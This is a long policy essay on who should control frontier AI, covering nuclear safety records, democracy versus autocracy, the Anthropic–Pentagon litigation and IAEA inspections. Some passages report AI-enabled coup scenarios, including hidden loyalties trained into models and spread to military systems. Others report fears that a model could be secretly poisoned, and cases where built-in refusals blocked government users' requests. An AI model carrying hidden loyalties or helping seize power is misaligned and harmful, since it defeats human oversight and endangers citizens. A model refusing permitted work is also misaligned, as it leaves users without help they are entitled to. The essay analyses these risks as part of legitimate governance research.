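Secrecy would probably harm a government AI programme in the same way. According to a National Academies volume on intelligence work, the parts of an organisation find it harder to understand one another as they specialise, and classification makes this worse. Classification also keeps out people who might notice a fault. A private company discovered the live anthrax from Dugway, and Transluce noticed activity by OpenAI's agents that OpenAI had missed. A classified AI laboratory would have fewer such outsiders, and its managers could hide an embarrassing failure by calling it a military secret.

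Rivalry also pushes states to take risks, with AI as with nuclear weapons. The Air Force kept armed bombers in the air for seven years after the Goldsboro crash because it feared a surprise attack, and the Soviet Union relied on a warning system that still had serious faults. A government in an AI race might feel this pressure more strongly than a company does, since it may believe it could lose a war and not just a market.

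The comparison with AI is weaker in other ways. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory may show nothing missing, whereas the armed missiles at Minot turned up as soon as somebody looked. The US Navy could lift a bomb from the seabed, but nobody can recover weights that have spread to thousands of computers. Warheads also don't move on their own, unlike the agents that hacked Hugging Face.

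Frontier AI is also useful every day. A government can keep a warhead under guard and hope never to use it, but a model that is locked away can't be used to cure diseases or make money. Any steward would therefore have to give many people access and accept more risk of misuse than those who guard a weapons depot do.

The organisations the Berkeley researchers admired understood their equipment almost completely and changed it slowly, whereas AI developers understand their models far less well and replace them within months. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* warns that even nuclear command systems may become less reliable as the Pentagon adds complex software to them. Even if a state used the same guards for AI as for its missiles, it could still lack the simple, stable technology that helped those guards succeed.

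Dangerous pathogens resemble AI more closely than warheads do in some respects. They multiply, so a small stolen sample can produce a large stock. They have peaceful uses in medicine, and many public and private laboratories hold them. States have a worse record with pathogens than with warheads. The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people, and the US Army unknowingly shipped live anthrax for more than a decade.

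None of this shows that companies would have done better. No company has had sole charge of a nuclear arsenal, and Boeing employees also kept a bad test result from their regulator. States have armed guards, legal powers to vet staff and punish theft, and no need to make a profit from what they hold. These are good reasons to involve a government in protecting a model's weights, even for someone who would not let the government decide how to use the model.

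Nuclear weapons began as government projects, and American law soon put the relevant knowledge under state control. Private companies developed frontier AI, and much of the knowledge is held by employees who can change jobs. A government that seized one company's weights would control that model, but it would also need to keep the company's engineers, and rival developers at home and abroad would still know how to build another.

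## Does it matter whether the government is democratic or authoritarian?

Democratic and authoritarian governments both had serious accidents with their weapons, and both hid some of those accidents. Several influential writers on AI would still trust only democracies with the most capable systems, because they worry less about accidents than about what a ruler could deliberately do with such a system.

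### The case for a democratic lead

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would inherently favour democracy, since it would probably improve propaganda and surveillance. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Its adversaries might eventually decide to stop competing and accept the same offer.

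Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the same year in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, that AI far more capable than any human could make a dictatorship permanent. A dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army and police would not have to fear coups and uprisings, as past dictators did. Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and so wants a system that can correct its errors. He also thinks a lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead of its rivals could stop for six months to check its systems, while one two months ahead would have no time to pause.

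Amodei was warier of democracies in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat, because China combines strong AI, autocratic government and high-tech surveillance. But he ranks democracies with strong AI second, ahead of other autocracies with large data centres and AI companies such as his own. He writes that democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would forbid mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

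Amodei's company, Anthropic, stands to gain from this argument. The Decoder reports that critics point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The ban on chip sales to China that he recommends would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it does not make the argument wrong.

### Elections, courts and news of failure

Advocates of democratic control expect several checks to work together. Voters can remove a government, courts can overrule it, and a legislature can refuse to fund it. In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner adds that generals may refuse illegal orders. He points out that these checks have lasted hundreds of years, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed the first time they were tested.

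A free press and a legal opposition can also tell a government about failures that its own officials would rather hide. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a major famine. Between 1959 and 1961, tens of millions of people starved in China while local officials reported greatly exaggerated harvests, and no newspaper or opposition party could contradict them. India has had no famine on that scale since independence. But Jean Drèze and Sen estimated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that because India's death rate in ordinary years was higher than China's, it had more extra deaths every eight years or so than the Chinese famine had caused. Newspapers and voters responded much better to sudden disasters than to slow ones, and some harms from AI, such as growing surveillance, could be slow.

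The history of government secrecy about weapons gives some support to those who trust democracies more. The United States disclosed its radiation experiments decades late, but it did so without a change in its system of government. Investigators could not get to Sverdlovsk to study the 1979 anthrax leak until the Soviet regime had collapsed.

### Rulers who need few supporters

Selectorate theory explains why a ruler's incentives might depend on the type of government. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. The coalition may be about half the voters in a democracy, while in a dictatorship it may be a few hundred generals, police chiefs and party officials.

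Suppose a ruler can spend $10 billion either on proper protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks or on payments to the supporters he needs. The protection would cost the full $10 billion and be worth $100 to each of 300 million citizens, or $30 billion in all. If he needs only 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $10 million, which they will prefer to the protection. If he needs 150 million, he can give each of them only about $67, so they will prefer the protection. With a budget of R and a public benefit worth b to each person, supporters prefer the payments whenever there are fewer than R/b of them, which here is 100 million.

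Small coalitions also tend to be loyal. A general who helps a rival take power can't be sure the rival will keep him on. If the rival could choose his 1,000 supporters from a million people, the general's chance of being among them might be only one in 1,000, so the current ruler can keep him loyal for modest pay.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone showed in 2008 that many of the book's statistical results did not survive a better control for democracy, so it is hard to tell whether coalition size matters or something else about democracies does. The theory also predicts a smaller difference between democratic and authoritarian governments when a disaster would hurt the ruler's own supporters, because money is no use to a general who dies in a pandemic. Amodei, who is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, thinks restraint on biological weapons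 has some chance because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. The theory gives more reason to fear that an authoritarian government will use AI against its own people than that it will be careless about a catastrophe its leaders would share.

### If AI replaces soldiers and officials

Even a dictator needs people to carry out his orders, and they sometimes refuse. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some officers held back from dragging legislators out, and 190 legislators voted to end martial law less than three hours after he announced it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

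In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what would happen if AI could do the work of such officers. They describe three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to the models it helped build, including military ones. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents and design weapons.

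In selectorate theory, all three would shrink the winning coalition, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power. With a budget of $10 billion, a dictator who needed ten supporters instead of 1,000 could give each of them $1 billion instead of $10 million. An elected president who no longer needed soldiers' cooperation could ignore the next election, and so would no longer need a majority of voters. In a coup of this kind, the president could use the democracy's own AI to turn it into a dictatorship.

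These scenarios are conjecture, and no government can yet run its army or police without people. But replacing even some of those people with AI would make a coup easier, because a leader would need to find fewer who are willing to take part. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and that independent teams examine the systems for hidden loyalties. They also recommend giving several institutions access to the strongest systems, so that a legislature or court could use AI to check the executive. Amodei also fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button" and suggests that branches of government other than the executive oversee military AI.

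### Facial recognition in China

Chinese police have already used AI to control protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied police purchases of facial recognition. The economists matched records of local unrest with government contracts and with the new software that suppliers registered. ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control* reports that the data covered 9,267 instances of unrest and nearly 3 million contracts.

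Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both. The economists therefore repeated the analysis using only unrest they could predict from the weather, which affects whether people gather in the street but should not affect police budgets. The results were similar.

They then tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Weather that usually brought people out to protest led to less unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other government departments made no difference. Police forces with more facial recognition also hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs, a small step towards what Davidson and colleagues fear.

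The suppliers also gained. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software products, including products for commercial customers. It was also three times as likely to begin exporting. Unrest led to purchases, which suppressed later unrest and paid for further innovation. This is evidence against an older view that autocracies are bad at advanced technology. But Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation.

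The study covers no democracies, so it cannot show that a democratic police force would behave differently. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a second paper by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest. On this evidence, a weak democracy may have more in common with an autocracy than with a strong democracy.

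### Democracies that weaken

A country can be a strong democracy when its government takes control of AI and a weak one ten years later. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg tracks such changes with the help of about 4,200 scholars and other experts, who assess more than 600 attributes of each country, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026). In its latest report, the institute no longer counts the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than 50 years. It now classes the country as an electoral democracy, a lower category, according to Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels*. The institute also found that nearly a quarter of the world's countries were becoming less democratic in 2025, including Italy and the United Kingdom.

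Most of the American decline came from weaker limits on the presidency, the same limits that Aschenbrenner expects to restrain a government AI project. Experts' ratings may partly reflect their pessimism. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little worldwide decline over the previous decade. American elections still removed politicians in November 2026. But elections are held only every two years, so they are a slow check on a president who can already command a powerful AI system.

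Secrecy can defeat these checks even in a healthy democracy. Aschenbrenner notes that neither Congress nor the vice president knew of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AI project. From 2006 a secret American court let the National Security Agency collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told senators that the agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor, showing that it did. In 2015 an appeals court, sitting in public, ruled the programme unlawful and Congress ended it, but most of the public had learned of it only because Snowden broke the law.

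### Democracy against autocracy as a race

*The AGI Entente Delusion*, by Tegmark, argues that the entente strategy is against American security interests whatever one thinks of China. Nobody yet knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so he thinks the winner of a race to build it could lose control just as the loser could. Current Affairs criticises Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. This division could be dangerous as well as crude, because in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, greater enmity leads to less safety.

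Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be the most dangerous situation, though he thinks a large lead for democracies would prevent one. But a rival that expects to face a superior army has good reason to hurry or to steal the leader's model weights. The leader must also choose to use its lead to improve safety. By the end of November 2026, the United States was far ahead in computing capacity but had passed no law to slow its own developers.

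Amodei's plan to deny China chips is easier to defend than his plan to build quickly. A ban on chip sales could lengthen the democracies' lead without making their own developers go faster, though it might make China less willing to agree to limits. How much that drawback matters depends on whether China would otherwise accept a deal or race anyway.

### China's account of itself

The Chinese government says it is democratic. Its white paper *China: Democracy That Works* (2021) describes a "whole-process people's democracy", which it judges by whether government responds to people's needs and not only by how they vote. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for AI to stay under human control. It also says all countries have an equal right to develop AI whatever their social system, and opposes exclusive blocs based on ideology.

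Within China, officials say that the state must balance development with security. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies whose generative AI could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Their systems' output must uphold "core socialist values". A national *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) also covers the use of AI to make biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI.

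Chinese scholars differ on how the state should exercise its power. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who has chaired a government expert committee on AI, favours "agile governance", in which regulators work with firms and adjust the rules as the technology changes. In 2023 scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a model law that would create a national AI office. Developers would need the office's permission only for AI uses listed as high-risk.

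China's system can respond to public complaints. In 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that delivery companies' algorithms set deadlines so short that riders broke traffic laws to meet them. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022 require companies to protect these workers' pay and rest. China can also require firms to do things that American developers have only promised to do, although the US government, too, restricted Anthropic's models within days in June 2026.

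The Chinese rules do much less to restrain the state. The 2023 rules cover services for the public but not systems that the police or army might build for themselves. The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts military and national security uses, but Europeans can challenge their governments in independent courts and vote them out. In China, the agency that enforces many of the AI rules also censors the internet, so a magazine can expose a delivery company more safely than it can expose the police.

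### Regime type and particular checks

Whether a country has competitive elections, legal opposition and courts that can overrule the leadership depends on its type of government. China's Communist Party could not accept all three and keep its monopoly on power. These checks matter most when the danger is that a government will use AI against its own citizens, and in that case there is good reason to prefer a democratic steward.

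Other protections depend much less on the type of government. Either a democracy or an authoritarian state could require two officials to approve every copy of a model's weights, or neglect to. Trained guards and regular inspections could make theft or an accident less likely under either. The record with nuclear and biological weapons gives less reason to prefer democracies for these protections, except that democracies have been more likely to expose their failures eventually.

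A democracy can also lose the checks that made it the better choice. If its leader could direct a powerful AI system through a handful of loyal aides, and the courts and legislature did not know what the system was doing, citizens would have to rely on the leader's good character until the next election. Even that election might not be fair, because the leader could use the same system against the opposition.

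## Can private companies restrain a government's use of AI?

A company that supplies a government with AI can refuse to allow certain uses, which might protect citizens when courts and legislatures do not. Anthropic tried this with the US military, setting two conditions on use. By November 2026 it had kept both conditions, but the Pentagon had shut it out of defence work.

### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

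American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found that the Pentagon had not treated the terms as a security risk at the time, and had given Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

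In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

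An overseas operation that month added to the mistrust. Media reports identified it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). An Anthropic executive had asked a military software supplier about Claude's role in the operation. The court record does not show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

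On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

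On February 27, shortly before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment and was also negotiating the contract, emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

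### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws, which define a supply-chain risk differently. The older one covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), as the law firm Jones Walker explains. Anthropic therefore sued in both California and Washington on March 9.

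On March 26, Lin, in California, blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older law. On August 27 she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic was not an adversary as the law defines the term, since it had stated its limits openly and nobody had shown a reason to expect sabotage. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

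The government's reasons had also changed during the case. In mid-March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it, and the government dropped the claim. It then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and that the government had offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. This answer is good but incomplete, because tests can miss a hidden behaviour, which is why Davidson and colleagues worry about secret loyalties in military AI.

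The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

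Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" how it works. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered what a supplier does to a product's function, not why. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system using Claude might fail to engage. It also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

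The evidence for that fear included occasions when built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In the incident the government cited in California, the users worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and had the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The incident shows that Anthropic can train a model to refuse, but it reveals little about how the military version would behave.

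The two courts applied different laws, so they could reach opposite results on the designations without contradicting each other. Their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy. Lin had rejected that explanation, noting that the same restrictions had been in force for two years and that nobody had called Anthropic a risk until the dispute became public. In his own assessment, Michael said the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. That is strong evidence that speech played some part, though the refusal plainly started the dispute.

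Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress passed the 2018 act to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quotes her warning that contractors must now "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

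### What Anthropic's four methods achieved

Anthropic refused the contract term and so avoided agreeing to uses it thought wrong. But a contract term restrains a government only if someone can tell whether the government complies. Lin found that Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor enforce its terms by technical means, so until the dispute, the two limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its promise.

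A limit trained into the model would work without anyone monitoring its use, whereas a company that relies on a contract may never learn of a breach. But the D.C. Circuit majority counted such a trained limit as manipulation, so if the ruling stands, a company that builds one into its product gives the Pentagon a legal ground to exclude it. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that followed Davidson and colleagues' advice and trained its models to refuse to help with a coup.

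Lin blocked the broadest measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the government eventually conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar contractors from all business with the company. Her rulings protected Anthropic from punishment for objecting, but they did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept the two limits. The Pentagon remained free to seek another supplier for the uses Anthropic had objected to.

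Publicity won Anthropic the support of retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google, who all filed briefs on its behalf. But on Lin's reading, Anthropic's public criticism also provoked the punishment.

### Rivals, punishment and dependence

The Pentagon had another supplier within hours of its break with Anthropic, when OpenAI announced a deal. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

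Private companies can prevent a government from using AI for a particular purpose only if every capable supplier refuses to provide it. Suppose there are five suppliers, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the government still has a 41% chance of finding a seller. If each has only a 50% chance of refusing, the government finds a seller 97% of the time. Real companies do not decide independently, because they watch one another. One company's refusal may embarrass the others into refusing too, but it also leaves them a larger contract to win.

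The state can also make refusal very expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it, worried about the designation. Read literally, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity would have applied to Amazon, which is both a defence contractor and Anthropic's main supplier of computing. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was by then blocking most of the measures.

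Technology trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. A smaller company with one large government customer might give in at the first threat, and the public would never hear of it. Besides the Pentagon, another department also had power over Anthropic, and in June it restricted exports of the company's models.

Anthropic had some protection because the government wanted its products. Trump said in February that the government would never do business with the company again. But on April 17, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, senior White House officials and Amodei discussed how they might work together on it. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to use the model.

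### Yahoo, Apple, Google and the telephone companies

Companies had refused the US government before. In 2007 it ordered Yahoo to hand over the communications of people believed to be abroad, without individual warrants. Yahoo argued before a secret court that the order was unconstitutional. It lost, and began to comply in 2008 under threat of fines of $250,000 a day. The public could not read most of the court papers until 2014.

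In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple had designed the phone so that the company itself could not read the contents. It fought the order publicly, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, published a letter explaining why he would not weaken that protection. The government dropped the case in March after an outside firm found a way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on whether Apple had to obey.

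Thousands of Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the Pentagon to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Under this pressure, Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, AT&T and other telephone companies helped the National Security Agency collect communications without warrants. USA Today reported in 2006 that one company, Qwest, refused to hand over its customers' call records because the agency had no court order. Customers sued the companies that had cooperated, and in 2008 Congress gave those companies immunity.

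Publicity helps explain Apple's and Google's refusals, since customers and employees could see what the companies did. But Yahoo and Qwest resisted in secret, so companies can resist without publicity. The companies differed more clearly in whose judgment of the law they accepted. The telephone companies that cooperated received letters saying that the president had authorised the programme and, in most cases, that the attorney general considered it lawful. Qwest wanted a court to decide, and Yahoo went to court itself.

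Cost mattered too. The contract Google gave up was tiny compared with its advertising revenue, and Apple could present its refusal as a reason to buy an iPhone. Yahoo gave in under the threat of mounting fines. These are a few famous cases, and companies that agreed or refused quietly may have behaved differently.

Qwest's refusal to hand its customers' call records to the NSA may have restrained the government more than Apple's refusal to help unlock an iPhone or Google's decision to leave Project Maven. The FBI found another way into the phone and the Pentagon found other contractors, but nobody else held the records of Qwest's customers.

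### Elected governments and unelected executives

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI took the work, also raised the concern that unelected executives might overrule an elected government. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks of a new weapon or tool.

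People who approve of Anthropic's two limits should take this objection seriously. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. If one company is allowed to refuse to assist surveillance, another could refuse to help defend an ally because its owner has investments in the attacking country. Soldiers may also die if a system they depend on refuses a task its makers failed to foresee.

The usual reply is that refusing to sell something is not the same as governing, just as a surgeon who refuses to take part in executions does not claim to run the prisons. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Hegseth himself had told him that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who would never raise such concerns, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that Anthropic held a veto.

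Michael's account of one Anthropic proposal counts against the company. He said that in December 2025 its leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but the arrangement would have let its executives judge particular operations while they were under way. A fixed limit, by contrast, is known in advance and gives a government time to plan around it or buy from another company.

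### When one supplier is indispensable

When a company refuses to supply a government, the government loses the difference in value between the product it wanted and the next best one it can get. If Claude is worth 100 units to the military and a rival's model is worth 95, the military loses 5 units when Anthropic refuses. If the best alternative is worth 20, it loses 80, and Anthropic has in effect decided what the military can do.

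If every supplier refuses to sell to a government, they can delay its policy for years, but elected politicians may still prevail, as they did over execution drugs in South Carolina. By 2016 the main manufacturers had stopped selling drugs for executions, and the state, which could not obtain them, executed nobody between 2011 and 2024. No company claimed to govern the state, but their refusals halted a policy that its legislature supported. In 2023 the legislature passed a law to hide suppliers' identities, and executions resumed the next year.

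A government at war may not have time to replace a supplier that refuses a request. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to the waters around Sevastopol, in Crimea, for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet, saying he feared escalating the war. Ukraine had requested the extension and had no comparable service, so his refusal came close to being a military decision.

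The argument that a company is merely declining to sell gets weaker as the government's alternatives get worse. It would have been fairly strong for Anthropic in February, when OpenAI could step in at once, and weaker in April if Mythos Preview had no equal. A government that can't do without a supplier can use a law such as the Defense Production Act to compel it. Doing so openly, subject to challenge in court, would at least be more honest than calling the supplier a threat while negotiating to buy its product.

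Compelling a company to cooperate would also remove it as a check, so much would depend on who decides what is lawful. Congress could debate and pass a law on which kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons the military may use. An "all lawful uses" standard initially leaves that judgement to the government's own lawyers, who after September 11 approved the warrantless collection that the telephone companies carried out.

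## What does the record of the IAEA, the WHO and similar bodies show?

An international body could oversee both companies and governments. Several such bodies have dealt with dangerous technologies and diseases for decades. The best known are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and the World Health Organization (WHO), which coordinates the response to epidemics.

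### Where an international body gets its power

States set an international body's tasks by treaty and fund it. They also decide whether to admit its inspectors and whether to punish anyone the inspectors catch. A board of 35 member states judges the IAEA's findings, but only the UN Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

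These bodies have small budgets. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a little over €400 million a year, less than half of which pays for nuclear inspections. The WHO's budget for 2026 and 2027 combined is $4.2 billion, and donors reserve much of its money for purposes they choose. The WHO began 2025 with about 9,400 staff and planned to cut nearly a quarter of the posts after the United States, its largest donor, announced that it was leaving.

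Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) that the staff of these bodies also have power of their own, because governments defer to their rules and expertise. The same rules can cause failures that no member state wanted. Staff may come to treat a procedure as the goal, apply one remedy to very different countries, or make exceptions so often that they become routine. In Rwanda in 1994, UN peacekeeping rules required neutrality and the consent of the warring parties, and officials treated a genocide as a civil war in which they should not take sides.

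When an international body fails, the remedy therefore depends on who was at fault. More money and wider powers would help if its members had given it too little of either, but could make things worse if the staff's own habits were to blame.

### How nuclear inspectors check a state

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. Each state declares its nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, compare the results with the state's records, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. For any period they can calculate:

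material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the result is larger than measurement error can explain, someone may have taken material. The agency counts 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. The calculation works well in a small laboratory. But a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could miss the loss of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors there depend more on cameras, seals and samples.

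The sum can't reveal material that a state never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, with thousands of staff. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex where IAEA inspectors regularly checked declared reactor fuel.

Member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that more than 140 countries have since brought into force. A state that accepts it must tell the agency about its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice for other buildings on a site where they are already working. They can also take swabs that reveal tiny traces of uranium.

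Iraq also provided the inspectors' best-known success. On March 7, 2003, after 218 inspections at 141 sites, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He added that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and the American-led team that searched the country concluded in 2004 that the programme had ended in 1991. The inspectors had reached the correct conclusion when governments with far larger intelligence budgets had not. However, Iraq had let the inspectors back in only under threat of invasion.

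In North Korea the agency detected a breach but could not stop it. The country declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but samples showed that it had done so more than once. When the agency asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its known plutonium production for eight years, but North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

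### Iran from June 2025 to November 2026

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. The agency stopped its inspections. It had planned its first visit to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan for the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

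Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. This contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, enough, at 25 kg a bomb, for the ten weapons mentioned in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, but it has not been able to check.

Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that had not been bombed (IAEA, 2025). Iran declared the agreement void on November 20, the date of a new board resolution, according to the text of an agency report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Another war began on February 28, 2026. The IAEA halted all its field inspections in Iran that month and made one routine visit to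 the Bushehr power plant in early June (IAEA, 2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that Bushehr was also the only place inspected in the quarter before the board met on November 19.

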